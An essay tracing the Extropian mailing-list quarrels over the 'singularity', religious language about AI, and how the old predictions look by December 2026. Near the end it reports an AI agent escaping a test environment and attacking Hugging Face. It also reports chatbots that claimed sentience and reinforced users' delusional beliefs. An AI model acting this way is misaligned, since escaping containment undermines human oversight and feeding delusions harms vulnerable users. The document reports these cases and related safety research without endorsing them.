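James Rogers, who was writing a free database for Linux, called the singularity "an easy way out" and an excuse to do nothing. He recommended acting as though it would never happen, "if only to get things done". This helps people finish their work, but it is poor advice if the singularity is possible and dangerous, because nobody who followed it would prepare.

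### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied ten hours after Sandberg's complaint, quoting two critical lines without saying who wrote them. One began "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity", and the other said that the concept had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". The following August he attributed the second line to Sandberg, adding "I believe", and Sandberg did not correct him. But Sandberg's complaint contains neither line, and Yudkowsky addressed part of his reply to "my good Lyle and More". Burkhead had also written that there would be no singularity, but whoever wrote the first line expected a wonderful posthuman future if people used "critical thinking, creativity, and hard work", which sounds much more like Max More. He probably wrote at least that line, though nothing in the exchange proves it.

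Yudkowsky had a reasonable defence against the charge of idleness. He separated problems that people had to solve before the singularity, such as artificial intelligence and improving brains, from those that smarter beings could solve afterwards, such as reviving people who had been frozen. His remark about zero costs was therefore "an attempt to quash an unnecessary thread", and he wanted everyone to work on the first group. He ranked better brains first and AI last because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI, though four years later he helped to found an institute to do so.

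He put off the questions of whether the singularity would be a good thing and whether the Powers would be ethical, saying that all anyone needed to know for now was "Almost certainly" and "of course". If he was wrong, it would be too late to work on these questions afterward. The religious tone did the most harm here, because it made the questions that most needed work look like ones the faithful had already answered.

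For the rest, Yudkowsky relied on authority. He said he knew from reading Hofstadter how far above one another minds could be, while his critics had never faced anything smarter than themselves. He also warned them that "if I say you're wrong, you're almost certainly wrong". When someone called him arrogant, he cited Sturgeon's law, the science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon's saying that 90% of everything is crap. By that law, he explained, his own ideas had a 10% chance of being right and his opponents' ideas had a 90% chance of being wrong. He also made a better point, that a theory is easier to refute than to build because one faulty step can ruin a chain of reasoning. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and Sturgeon's law applies to refutations too. He added that the number of new ideas in a message was what counted on an Extropian list and that their truth "also counts,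 but not as much", which was more or less the opposite of the rule Sandberg was asking for.

After this the discussion improved. Sullivan was willing to keep the word "singularity" as poetry, like "sunrise", which people use without believing that the sun goes up. But Sullivan doubted that future minds would be incomprehensible. A universal computer can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory, and Sullivan suggested that human minds may have crossed a similar threshold. If so, greater minds would invent things that people never could in practice, but people could still understand the results. Sullivan wrote "_I'd_ call it a Singularity" if someone turned the whole Earth into a brain to solve one difficult game of FreeCell, the computer card game, even though this would be perfectly comprehensible.

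Yudkowsky answered with the "Perceptual Transcend" and an argument that the Powers would discover the meaning of life. He wrote that he now understood his earlier statements had sounded like faith, and asked whether the new one was "sufficiently atheist for you?" Sullivan remained "highly unconvinced", and asked how Yudkowsky, who did not know the meaning of life, could know that a being that found it would be ethical. Sullivan also replied "I care" to Yudkowsky's statement that, if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not, ethically speaking, care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

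On 4 December, Yudkowsky quoted another member, without naming them, who complained that he had offered a "measure of smartness" but no way of measuring anything. The critic noted that nobody even had a general benchmark for desktop computers, and said that intelligence was probably a bundle of separate skills. Yudkowsky proposed the SAT, the American college admission test, as a measure of the ability to trace single causal links, and added, "I don't know why."

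In the argument about idleness, Peter McCluskey said he found the singularity highly motivating, but admitted that it made him more complacent about a few things, such as research on cryonics. "See? The harm's done, already," wrote Eugene Leitl, who pointed out how few qualified scientists worked on freezing people safely. He admitted in a postscript that he was not doing such research himself and had not signed up to be frozen. Paul Wakfer, who had done both, called it "*insane*" to want to see the future and do almost nothing about cryonics, since there was no proof that current methods preserved anyone's mind. Sandberg guessed, without data, that 95% of people would become passive if told that individuals could change the entire future, because people find so much responsibility frightening.

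In *Humour and Sacred Cows*, Sandberg (1996) proposed a general test of whether people can joke about a belief. If they can't, they are probably protecting something weak, so he argued that transhumanism should "always be serious but never solemn".

 

The test reveals more about the person who holds a belief than about whether the belief is true, since people joke about both true and false things. Yudkowsky joked freely throughout the quarrel and did not change his position. Three days later Hara Ra remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology. That was a fair criticism of the passage about the meaning of life, but the same substitution can make a claim that isn't religious, such as a weather forecast, sound like theology.

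Sandberg objected to the conclusion that ascension would happen by itself, not really to the vocabulary. A week after his essay on jokes, he wrote in *A new year, a new era* that he hoped 1997 would bring everyone "one year towards ascension!"

### The professor and the chickens

Eight months later, Yudkowsky gave way on one point in a message titled *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997). He told the list about a professor working on more efficient chickens who had read *Staring into the Singularity*, liked it, and said, "Perhaps I'll retire, since everything I do is going to be obsoleted anyway." Yudkowsky asked whether feeding more people wouldn't help to bring the singularity about, and the professor agreed and decided not to retire. Yudkowsky reacted with several lines of question marks and admitted that the idea "CAN lead to passivity".

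A week of complaints had not persuaded Yudkowsky, but one professor who changed his mind within a minute did, though a single case is slight evidence. Yudkowsky conceded a point about the idea's effect on readers. He did not take this as a reason to doubt the idea, and asked only how to present it better. E. Shaun Russell suggested explaining that a singularity needs people to build it, so there would be none if everyone sat back to worship it. Sandberg recommended "dynamic optimism", the belief that people can make things better, over the passive belief that things will get better anyway.

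By February 1998 Yudkowsky had left the list because he thought there were more efficient ways to spend his life. He also owned a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". He was evidently still enthusiastic about the Singularity, though the shirt doesn't establish that he expected it in 2005.

### Hanson asks for a model

In September 1998, Hanson tried a more systematic approach, asking everyone to discuss one person's view, Vinge's. He thought many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Discussions therefore broke up into lists of possibilities, and no single view got enough criticism for anyone to make progress. The messages he exchanged with Finney, Vinge and others are collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

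Finney began with the claim that faster processors bring faster progress, and found two problems with it. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, growth had sped up greatly although human brains ran no faster. In the past century, computers had become enormously faster without much effect on growth. He answered that the combined power of all computers might still be too small to matter compared with that of all the world's brains, and that computers would overtake brains within a few decades.

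Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. If output then followed total computing power, the economy might double every two years, growing about 41% a year. That would be an astonishing change, since an economy growing 3% a year takes 23 years to double. But Hanson doubted that it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, and it is far slower than a takeoff lasting a few hundred hours. Even this rough calculation gave members something to argue about besides whether they were worshipping.

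Finney used the same approach on the popular claim that people will understand posthumans no better than insects understand people. He wrote that a butterfly probably understands nothing, but its instincts contain a working model of the world, including a rule to avoid large animals. That rule works fairly well with humans, and lice and cockroaches thrive by living with them. People might likewise predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that matter to them. The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it sound, because people also kill insects with insecticide, which the insects' model does not include.

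Sullivan argued that much of what the Extropians were waiting for had already happened. Companies already make things too complicated for any one person to understand fully, such as the Boeing 747. Such a company has no superhuman consciousness, but its ordinary chief executive makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier work by other people. On his account, superhuman intelligence comes from organisation and doesn't require anything to wake up.

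Vinge also ranked the possibilities, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. He put a very fast takeoff through widely distributed systems first. Second was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software, so he was not treating the singularity as inevitable. But he gave neither probabilities nor much reasoning, and Hanson, who had wanted an analysis to test, gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle." Hanson compared him to Drexler, who had published a great deal on nanotechnology but had not, to Hanson's knowledge, publicly defended his dramatic private opinions about how soon it would come.

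The debate still led Vinge and Yudkowsky to narrow some of their claims, but neither man stopped expecting a singularity.

### The paper Sandberg wanted

In January 1999 a list member, Chris Wolcomb, proposed an "Anti-Singularity Party" that would stop the singularity, by force if necessary. Sandberg objected to the force but shared some of Wolcomb's irritation. He imagined a customer at "Uncle Eli's Shop of Technological Determinism" who can choose a light, medium or "Goo" singularity but can't buy a history without one.

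Sandberg thought the idea of the singularity became unhealthy when people combined a millennialist feeling that something big would happen in their lifetime, a belief that technology made it certain, and transhumanist ideas about what it would involve. Believers could then dismiss any counterargument by saying that superintelligent beings would be too clever for present reasoning to apply. They also treated a complex process as a single thing, whereas Sandberg preferred to think of the singularity as a historical development like the industrial revolution. He complained that people on the mailing list knew too little social science to discuss it properly.

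This was the most useful criticism anyone on the list made of the language, because it showed where the language damaged the reasoning. If nothing people can work out now applies to the singularity, then no argument can count for or against it, and nobody has grounds to claim that it will be good.

Sandberg was also worried about appearances. In August 1999, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted, he said that transhumanists who made unsupported claims gave opponents something easy to attack. A few months earlier, Sandberg had said he would leave the transhumanist idea itself alone and change its surroundings, for instance with more art and perhaps "softer light on the list".

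Sandberg himself eventually wrote the well-researched paper he had asked for in 1996. In *Models of Technological Singularity*, Sandberg (2013) distinguished nine meanings of "singularity" and reviewed mathematical models of growth. He found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. For example, suppose an economy starts out growing by 3% a year. If the rate stays fixed, growth is exponential and the economy never becomes infinite. If the rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, the formula reaches infinity after 33 years. If the rate rises only with the tenth root of the size, the formula reaches infinity after 333 years.

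A real economy would run into some limit before then. One contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* had made this point in a physicist's terms, writing that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". The dispute is then about how strong the returns and the resistance are, and people can try to measure both. The paper Sandberg finally got therefore gave the believers better grounds than he had allowed them in 1996, although it did not support their certainty.

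### Written rules

The Extropians had rules against dogma before the quarrel began. More posted the Extropian Principles to the list in July 1996 because many newer subscribers might never have read them. He described them as attitudes that Extropians held in common "to various degrees". The principles did not prevent the quarrel four months later. Nobody enforced them, and members disagreed about their purpose. In an exchange that Kurt Rongey quoted that July, More wanted to broaden the appeal of Extropian ideas, while Hanson wanted to find out which ideas the members really shared. Hanson had no interest in promoting an idea that did not attract most of them.

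More's wording against religion stayed firm. The 1998 version of the Principles contrasted transhumanist values with "an external religious authority", and More (2013) placed transhumanism among philosophies of life that reject "faith, worship, and the supernatural". But people can reject worship in principle and still drift into it in practice, as Sandberg had complained.

In the Singularitarian Principles, last revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky expected everyone who took the singularity seriously to try to influence it in the final years before it happened, and he wanted to settle in advance who would count as a singularitarian. Singularitarians had to work for the singularity and be loyal to it rather than to singularitarianism. These rules addressed the passivity he had conceded in 1997 and the danger of a sect, but not the religious vocabulary.

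His SL4 list managed quality by controlling who posted and how long discussions ran. Moderators called "list snipers" could order members to drop a thread. Limiting the list to people already used to extreme ideas kept out gushing newcomers, and probably also people who would have asked why anyone should believe in a singularity at all.

Yudkowsky's fullest treatment of the problem was a series of essays in December 2007. In *Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult*, he argued that groups naturally slide towards cultishness, as an unplugged refrigerator warms up, so even members of a good cause have to keep working against the slide. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes how moderate members leave a group after a setback, so the remaining members are more fervent on average. The Extropians had seen how this might start, when Lorrey begged Burkhead not to quit the list. In *Resist the Happy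 Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky advised readers who were in love with a great idea to split it into smaller ideas and judge each one separately. He had done this himself a few months earlier, when he divided the singularity into three schools.

The essays gave good advice about thinking rather than wording, but they did not require anyone to give up a particular belief. Yudkowsky still thought an intelligence explosion was likely. His standards had changed more than that belief had. In 1996 he had ranked truth below novelty, but in November 2001 he wrote that the only thing that mattered about a put-down of spirituality was whether it was true.

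### Giving up the word

Yudkowsky also disowned much of his early writing. He marked the Singularitarian Principles and *Staring into the Singularity* as obsolete, and asked readers to treat anything he had written before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name. He no longer thought that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical. Sullivan had pointed out the weakness in that belief in 1996, but Yudkowsky's 2008 essays describe a slow change of mind that came from working out how such a machine might fail. His tone changed too. When Stross asked in January 2001 why people saw Extropians as a joke for their "unmitigated optimism", Yudkowsky replied that he took pride in being the first to point out "an ominous cloud of doom".

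The Singularity Institute changed its name for a more commercial reason. In late 2012 it sold its annual summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and agreed to take a new name so that people would stop confusing the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The new name sounded more like an academic laboratory's, but the staff still expected an intelligence explosion.

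Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that people had used it in too many different senses, and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he chose more precise terms. He kept Good's term "intelligence explosion" and still thought one might happen. *The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020) credits Bostrom, rather than Kurzweil, with making the idea respectable.

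The new vocabulary somewhat distanced Bostrom from writers such as Vinge and Kurzweil, though he shared their central expectation, and critics can fairly call that repackaging. But it also made the claim easier to examine, because readers can ask whether a machine outperforms the best people in nearly every field and what evidence would show it. By contrast, in 1996 Forste could not find two Extropians who agreed on what a singularity was.

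In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More met online to debate the future of AI again, as Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports. Yudkowsky had once asked whether the Powers would be ethical and answered "of course". He had co-written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the time of the 2026 debate.

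## Why did the religious language persist?

By 2014 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had given up most of the religious vocabulary, but other people kept using it. In July 2026 Sam Altman and Elon Musk both announced that the singularity had begun. The language lasted partly because it gave some people a purpose and a hope of escaping death, and partly because it drew publicity. Outsiders' scorn probably also helped, by driving away people who disliked the tone. There is less evidence that the language brought in money for AI research. Since 2025 chatbots themselves have also produced talk of awakening.

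### Purpose, and the hope of not dying

In December 1996, in the thread Forste had started, Peter McCluskey explained why he found the singularity so motivating. He said that the more suddenly electronic intelligence comes to dominate the world, the easier it is to imagine one person deciding whether friendly or hostile beings will run it. Sandberg guessed that 95% of people would become passive instead, and thought they would probably ask their politicians to make sure the singularity never happened.

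Both men could be right. If 1,000 people read about the singularity and 950 turn away, the other 50 write the next messages, and a newcomer to the list meets only people the idea motivates. So a way of talking can survive even if it puts off nearly everyone who hears it. But McCluskey's reason depends on a sudden, decisive event, and a writer can describe such an event in plain words. His reason therefore better explains why people held on to the idea of a single moment of awakening than why they wrote of "the Apotheosis".

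The hope of escaping death is close to religion. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) quotes Moravec's view that the worst aspect of dying is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function", which a copy of the mind would prevent. According to Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil*, the documentary *Transcendent Man* shows Kurzweil promising to resurrect his father and swallowing hundreds of supplements in the hope of living until he can upload his mind. Krueger (2005) notes in *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* that European media philosophers in particular compare such hopes with those of the Gnostics, an ancient religious movement that wanted to free the spirit from the body.

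But a promise of immortality does not by itself keep a movement going. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes the Panacea Society, which began in the English town of Bedford in 1919. Its members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford and that they would live there for ever with Jesus. The last of them died in 2012. Kurzweil offered much the same reward, but his readers could also see computers getting better every year.

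Hope also doesn't explain why people who expect AI to kill everyone describe it in equally apocalyptic terms. Singler, in an essay that Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that both the hope and the despair come from anxiety. This explanation covers more cases, but it is hard to test because almost any strong feeling about the future would fit it.

### Geraci's argument about prestige and money

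Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest case that the language lasted because it was useful. He gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a set of beliefs in the popular books of Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others, and compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world:

| In the ancient writings | In Apocalyptic AI |
|---|---|
| Good and evil divide the world | Mind and body are separate, and only the mind has value |
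| Good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| God will soon establish a new kingdom | Technology will soon produce a world of computation |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |

Most of these authors reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci argues that the familiar pattern of salvation still gives their books cultural authority. The books shape what the public, companies and governments expect from robotics and AI, and those expectations affect who gets funding.

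He has good evidence that the books found an audience. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of them. The Tribeca Film Festival chose *Transcendent Man* as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 entries. Singularity University, backed by Google and Nokia, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places in its first graduate class. Ridicule brought Kurzweil nearly as much attention as belief did. *Rolling Stone* profiled him in 2009, although the writer disagreed with him and quoted several opponents, and Religion Dispatches suggests that some reporters thought they were exposing him to ridicule.

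There is less evidence about public money. In 2001 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, helped sponsor a conference on using technology to improve human performance. Two of its officials, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, edited the proceedings and argued that such improvement should be a national priority in education. Bainbridge later helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a deliberate attempt to give transhumanism some of the forms of a religion. According to Religioscope's *Transhumanism* (2011), the order hoped to "permeate our universe with benign intelligence". Kurzweil spoke in Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003, and Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its nanotechnology spending. A congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report.

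But that money was for nanotechnology, not robotics or AI, and Kurzweil was one advocate among many. The part of his testimony that Geraci quotes, about a species that "didn't stay on the ground" or on the planet, would suit any speech in favour of exploration. The law also reflected worries about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines, so the same talk could lead to scrutiny as well as funding.

Geraci also concedes that robotics research does not depend on these promises. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the subject before. Most of the essays in *IEEE Spectrum*'s special issue opposed the singularity, but he takes their publication as a sign of the idea's influence. If hostile and friendly attention both count as support for his argument, it is hard to see what would count against it.

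His account of Japan is a more serious problem for the strong version of the argument. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the buddha-nature within them", though he seems to have meant that everything does. Japan welcomed robots without promises of mind uploading, so religion may help a technology win acceptance even when it isn't apocalyptic.

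Critics of today's AI companies make a similar argument about motives. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, quoted by Religion News Service, write that some people who sign public warnings about AI use the danger as "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment, though they accept that other signatories are sincere. An essay on The Immanent Frame, a site about religion and society, argues that talk of a weightless "cloud" distracts people from mines, cooling systems and undersea cables. Companies may well benefit in both ways, but that doesn't prove that anyone chose the language for that reason.

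### A shortage of ordinary words

English words for clever people stop at "genius", so anyone who wants to describe a mind far above that level soon turns to angels and gods. Geraci (2007), in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, found that characters in novels and films feel both fear and attraction when they meet intelligent machines. In 1917, the theologian Rudolf Otto had called a similar mixture the "numinous", the feeling of being in the presence of something holy. If people feel something similar about machines, they are likely to describe them in religious language.

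Writers in Japan borrowed from the religions around them, which supports this explanation. They drew on *kami*, the spiritual power that Shinto followers find in trees, rivers and some manufactured objects, rather than on the Rapture. Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton in 1928 to celebrate the emperor's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors prayed to it.

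The shortage of words did not last. Good had written of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and by 2010 Chalmers made the whole argument with "AI+" and "AI++". A lack of words explains why writers first borrowed from religion, but not why they continued after they had alternatives. The phrase "wake up" had also been in ordinary use all along.

### The cultic milieu

In 1972 the sociologist Colin Campbell offered a general explanation of how rejected ideas survive. In his entry *Cult* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, he defines the "cultic milieu" as a society's deviant beliefs and practices, together with the people, groups and media that carry them. His examples include spiritualism, faith healing, alien intelligences and lost civilisations. People in the milieu know that outsiders reject their ideas, which gives them a common cause, and they read the same magazines and go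 to the same lectures. They are also "seekers", who tend to find some truth in every doctrine and regard each move to a new one as progress. Most of the groups are short-lived, but Kaplan and Lööw emphasise in *The Cultic Milieu* (2002) that the milieu persists while people move between them.

Much of this fits the transhumanist mailing lists. Cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence have little to do with one another technically, but they were discussed on the same lists, so a person who came for one soon met the others. Members knew that outsiders laughed at them. The Extropy Institute eventually closed, but some of its members moved to SL4 and LessWrong, where discussion of its subjects continued. In June 2025, Clark forwarded Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* to a Google group whose address begins with "extro" (Clark, 2025).

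Seekership fits the Extropians badly. Campbell's seeker would not have told fellow members "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" In their own definition of their philosophy, which Goertzel quotes, the Extropians called for "rational thinking", and they spent much of their time telling one another that they were wrong. Jules Evans, quoted on the blog Roughly Daily, described a list of about a hundred people, including Moravec and Drexler, as "arguably the greatest concentration of brain power since fifth-century Athens". That is absurd, but a list that included a leading roboticist was not cut off from science in the way that faith healers are. Campbell's idea better describes how the language spread than how members judged it.

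Outsiders may also have helped preserve the language by rejecting it. Suppose a hundred people are interested in superintelligence and half of them dislike the religious tone. If the subject's bad reputation drives away forty of those fifty, but only ten of the others, fifty people remain and ten of them dislike the tone. The share who dislike it has fallen from 50% to 20% without anyone changing their mind. Katja Grace used to believe that one should never mention the subject if one wanted to be taken seriously. That kind of pressure would have this effect, although nobody has counted the people who stayed away.

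Dismissal also stopped persuading those who stayed. In 2007, a reader defending the singularitarians on Dale Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi, said he had already lowered his estimates to account for AI's past failures and the mixed opinions of computer scientists. He would not lower them further in response to Carrico's disbelief "without new particular arguments". This was reasonable, and critics who objected mainly to the tone had no such arguments to give him.

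However, scorn explains the religious language on the mailing lists better than it explains the religious language at the companies. If scorn had been the main cause, the language should have faded after 2014, when respectable researchers took up the subject. Bostrom's drier vocabulary did spread, but the chants of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI came later.

### Awakening talk in 2025 and 2026

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. The essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He wrote that the industry was building "a brain for the world", that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people would probably decide to "plug in". The last sentence has the form of a blessing: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

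Altman used the old words for milder claims. Vinge thought nobody could see past the singularity. Altman, who wrote as if that horizon had already been crossed, predicted that AI systems would probably find novel insights in 2026, that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027, and that people in the 2030s would still swim in lakes. The brain for the world he described would be "extremely personalized and easy for everyone to use", which makes it more like Wells's encyclopaedia than Teilhard's single mind. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but admitted that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help.

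Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that if the singularity can begin while daily life seems normal, people can treat every new ability as another sign of it. This makes the claim that it has begun hard to disprove. The article reports that Altman told a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Musk wrote much the same in response to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The analyst Brian Jackson objected that the agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it, could not sustain itself, and stopped when OpenAI shut it down.

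The word "singularity" reached Altman's readers through Vinge and then Kurzweil's book. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology says more broadly that many powerful people in technology companies are associated with transhumanism, and that its ideas have reached a wider public. That supports the view that the language generally descends from transhumanism, but it doesn't show that Altman took any particular phrase from the Extropians. Clark's message shows only that Altman's essay reached such a list. Some current religious talk clearly has other sources. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) describes lectures in which the investor Peter Thiel reinterprets the New Testament's Antichrist as a force that blocks the way to a transhumanist heaven.

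#### Conversations between models

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, which had been given hardly any instructions. The conversations usually moved from greetings to the nature of consciousness, then to profuse thanks, and finally to spiritual verse, emojis and messages that contained only "silence". No one on the mailing lists had described this. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times, and "eternal" appeared in 199. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

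Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, because conversations drifted towards it from many starting points, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though Claude had been given a specific task or role. But when the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual part began. The experiment's strangest results therefore came from keeping the two programs talking after they would otherwise have stopped.

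Bowman and Fish, who both work at Anthropic, discuss the likely cause in *Claude Finds God*. Bowman thought training had made the model slightly warm and open-hearted, and that each copy then amplified the other's warmth. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the warmth would grow more than a hundredfold in fifty replies. The interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that such a loop should become increasingly manic, whereas the conversations eventually calm down. Fish agreed that the shifts between phases were puzzling, and neither man claimed to know the full explanation.

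Bowman had also tried to get the models to produce the apocalyptic prophecies that some users had posted online, but got almost none. The blissful conversations, with their "Namaste" and silences, sound more like Buddhism or Hinduism than like Vinge. They resemble the Extropians' messages, but that doesn't show that those messages influenced them.

Other companies' models behave in similar ways. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) had six models, each from a different company, talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Several reached the bliss state, and those conversations led to the safest answers on later tests. But the models rated the world as less "alive" than people do when they answered a questionnaire without such a conversation beforehand, so the mysticism evidently depends on the setting. Training may matter too, since hugobowne's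 summary in *Model Welfare Assessment* lists reduced spiritual behaviour in Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep attending to their own processing. The models then described having experiences in strikingly similar terms, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. But they had all learned from much human writing about consciousness, which could explain the similarity whether or not they experienced anything.

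#### Users who believe they have awakened a chatbot

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. Every participant had discussed awakening, consciousness, superintelligence or related themes at least four times. One claimed to be "the literal god of realness", who wakes others up and shows them the way back to their souls. The chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient in all but one person's logs. In one case it wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. These people were not typical users, so the study can't show how common such beliefs are.

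Safety researchers now test for the problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes instructions for playing a user who thinks the chatbot is conscious and treats its replies as proof, saying things like "a normal chatbot wouldn't have said that".

When these users talk of "awakening", they mean that a particular companion has begun to feel, whereas Vinge was mostly concerned with what machines would be able to do. The word has also been used in religion for centuries, so its use by both groups is not evidence that today's users got it from the lists of the 1990s.

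The machine itself now takes part in the conversation. A believer on the Extropians' list wrote to a crowd, and somebody like Sandberg was likely to object by the next morning. A chatbot's user writes in private to a program that may agree within seconds and offer new evidence for the belief. How often this happens depends on the model. In the tests described in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o at one point claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". The newer GPT-5 was more likely to challenge false beliefs and avoid such claims, although one assessor noticed that it had corrected a delusion and reinforced it in the same sentence.

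## Which of the dismissed claims have held up?

By December 2026, the claims about what machines could do had held up better than those about dates or about networks waking up. Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 could still come true, and it looked far less extravagant than it had in 1993. Yudkowsky's prediction of 2021 had proved wrong. The 2009 AAAI panel may still be right that the radical outcomes are unlikely, but it gave no probability or date.

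| Claim | Score in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Open | Machines beat the best people in some fields but not in nearly all, and four years remain |
| Vinge, 1993: improving human intelligence is an easier route than pure AI | Failed so far | AI has gone much further |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: a singularity by 2021 | Failed | Nothing like it happened |
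| Yudkowsky, 1996: faster hardware alone will bring it about | Failed as a forecast | Progress also needed new methods and vast amounts of text |
| Vinge and Goertzel, 1990s: a network may wake up unplanned | Failed where it had a date, otherwise too vague to score | Companies trained today's systems deliberately |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: the "Powers" will be ethical | Open | No such being exists, and Yudkowsky has withdrawn the claim |
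| AAAI panel, 2009: the radical outcomes are unlikely | Too vague to score | No probability and no date |
| AAAI panel, 2009: criminals and hostile governments might use AI | Borne out | Attackers now use it routinely |

### Vinge's window

Vinge named exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. His prediction can therefore be proved wrong at the end of 2030, unlike one whose date is always thirty years away.

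His forecast looks best in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct.

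The work began as a partnership, one of Vinge's four routes, and ended closer to another. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Other abilities lag behind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but is a poor judge of research proposals is not yet far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Vinge never said how many fields would be enough, so people may still disagree in 2030 about whether he was right.

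Technological unemployment, one of the signs he expected, has not appeared either. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America (December 2026).

### A date from doubling times

Yudkowsky's two dates, 2021 and about 2025, were both wrong. In 2021 the chatbot ChatGPT was still a year from release, and no computer could do the work of a human researcher. In *Nanotechnology*, written on 28 November 1996, he also told a stranger that human history would end "in less than thirty years". That period ended on 28 November 2026, eight days after Alpöge released the proof.

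In the same message, Yudkowsky called his own arguments "totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days of doubling, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, his dates will look only slightly wrong. But nothing like the runaway growth in computing power he expected has happened.

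The hardware arrived roughly on time. Moravec had estimated that matching the brain would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, and Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 can do about ten times as many simple arithmetic operations. The two units aren't quite the same, and an H100 by itself plainly isn't a mind. Vinge had predicted that the software would take "lots of false starts", so thinking machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

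Better hardware alone doesn't seem to explain recent progress either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied figures from OpenAI on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown. In a well-known version from 2020, cutting the loss by 10% takes about eight times as much computing power, and cutting it by another 10% takes eight times as much again. Better methods are the most likely explanation for much of the difference, though OpenAI's spending on computers also matters.

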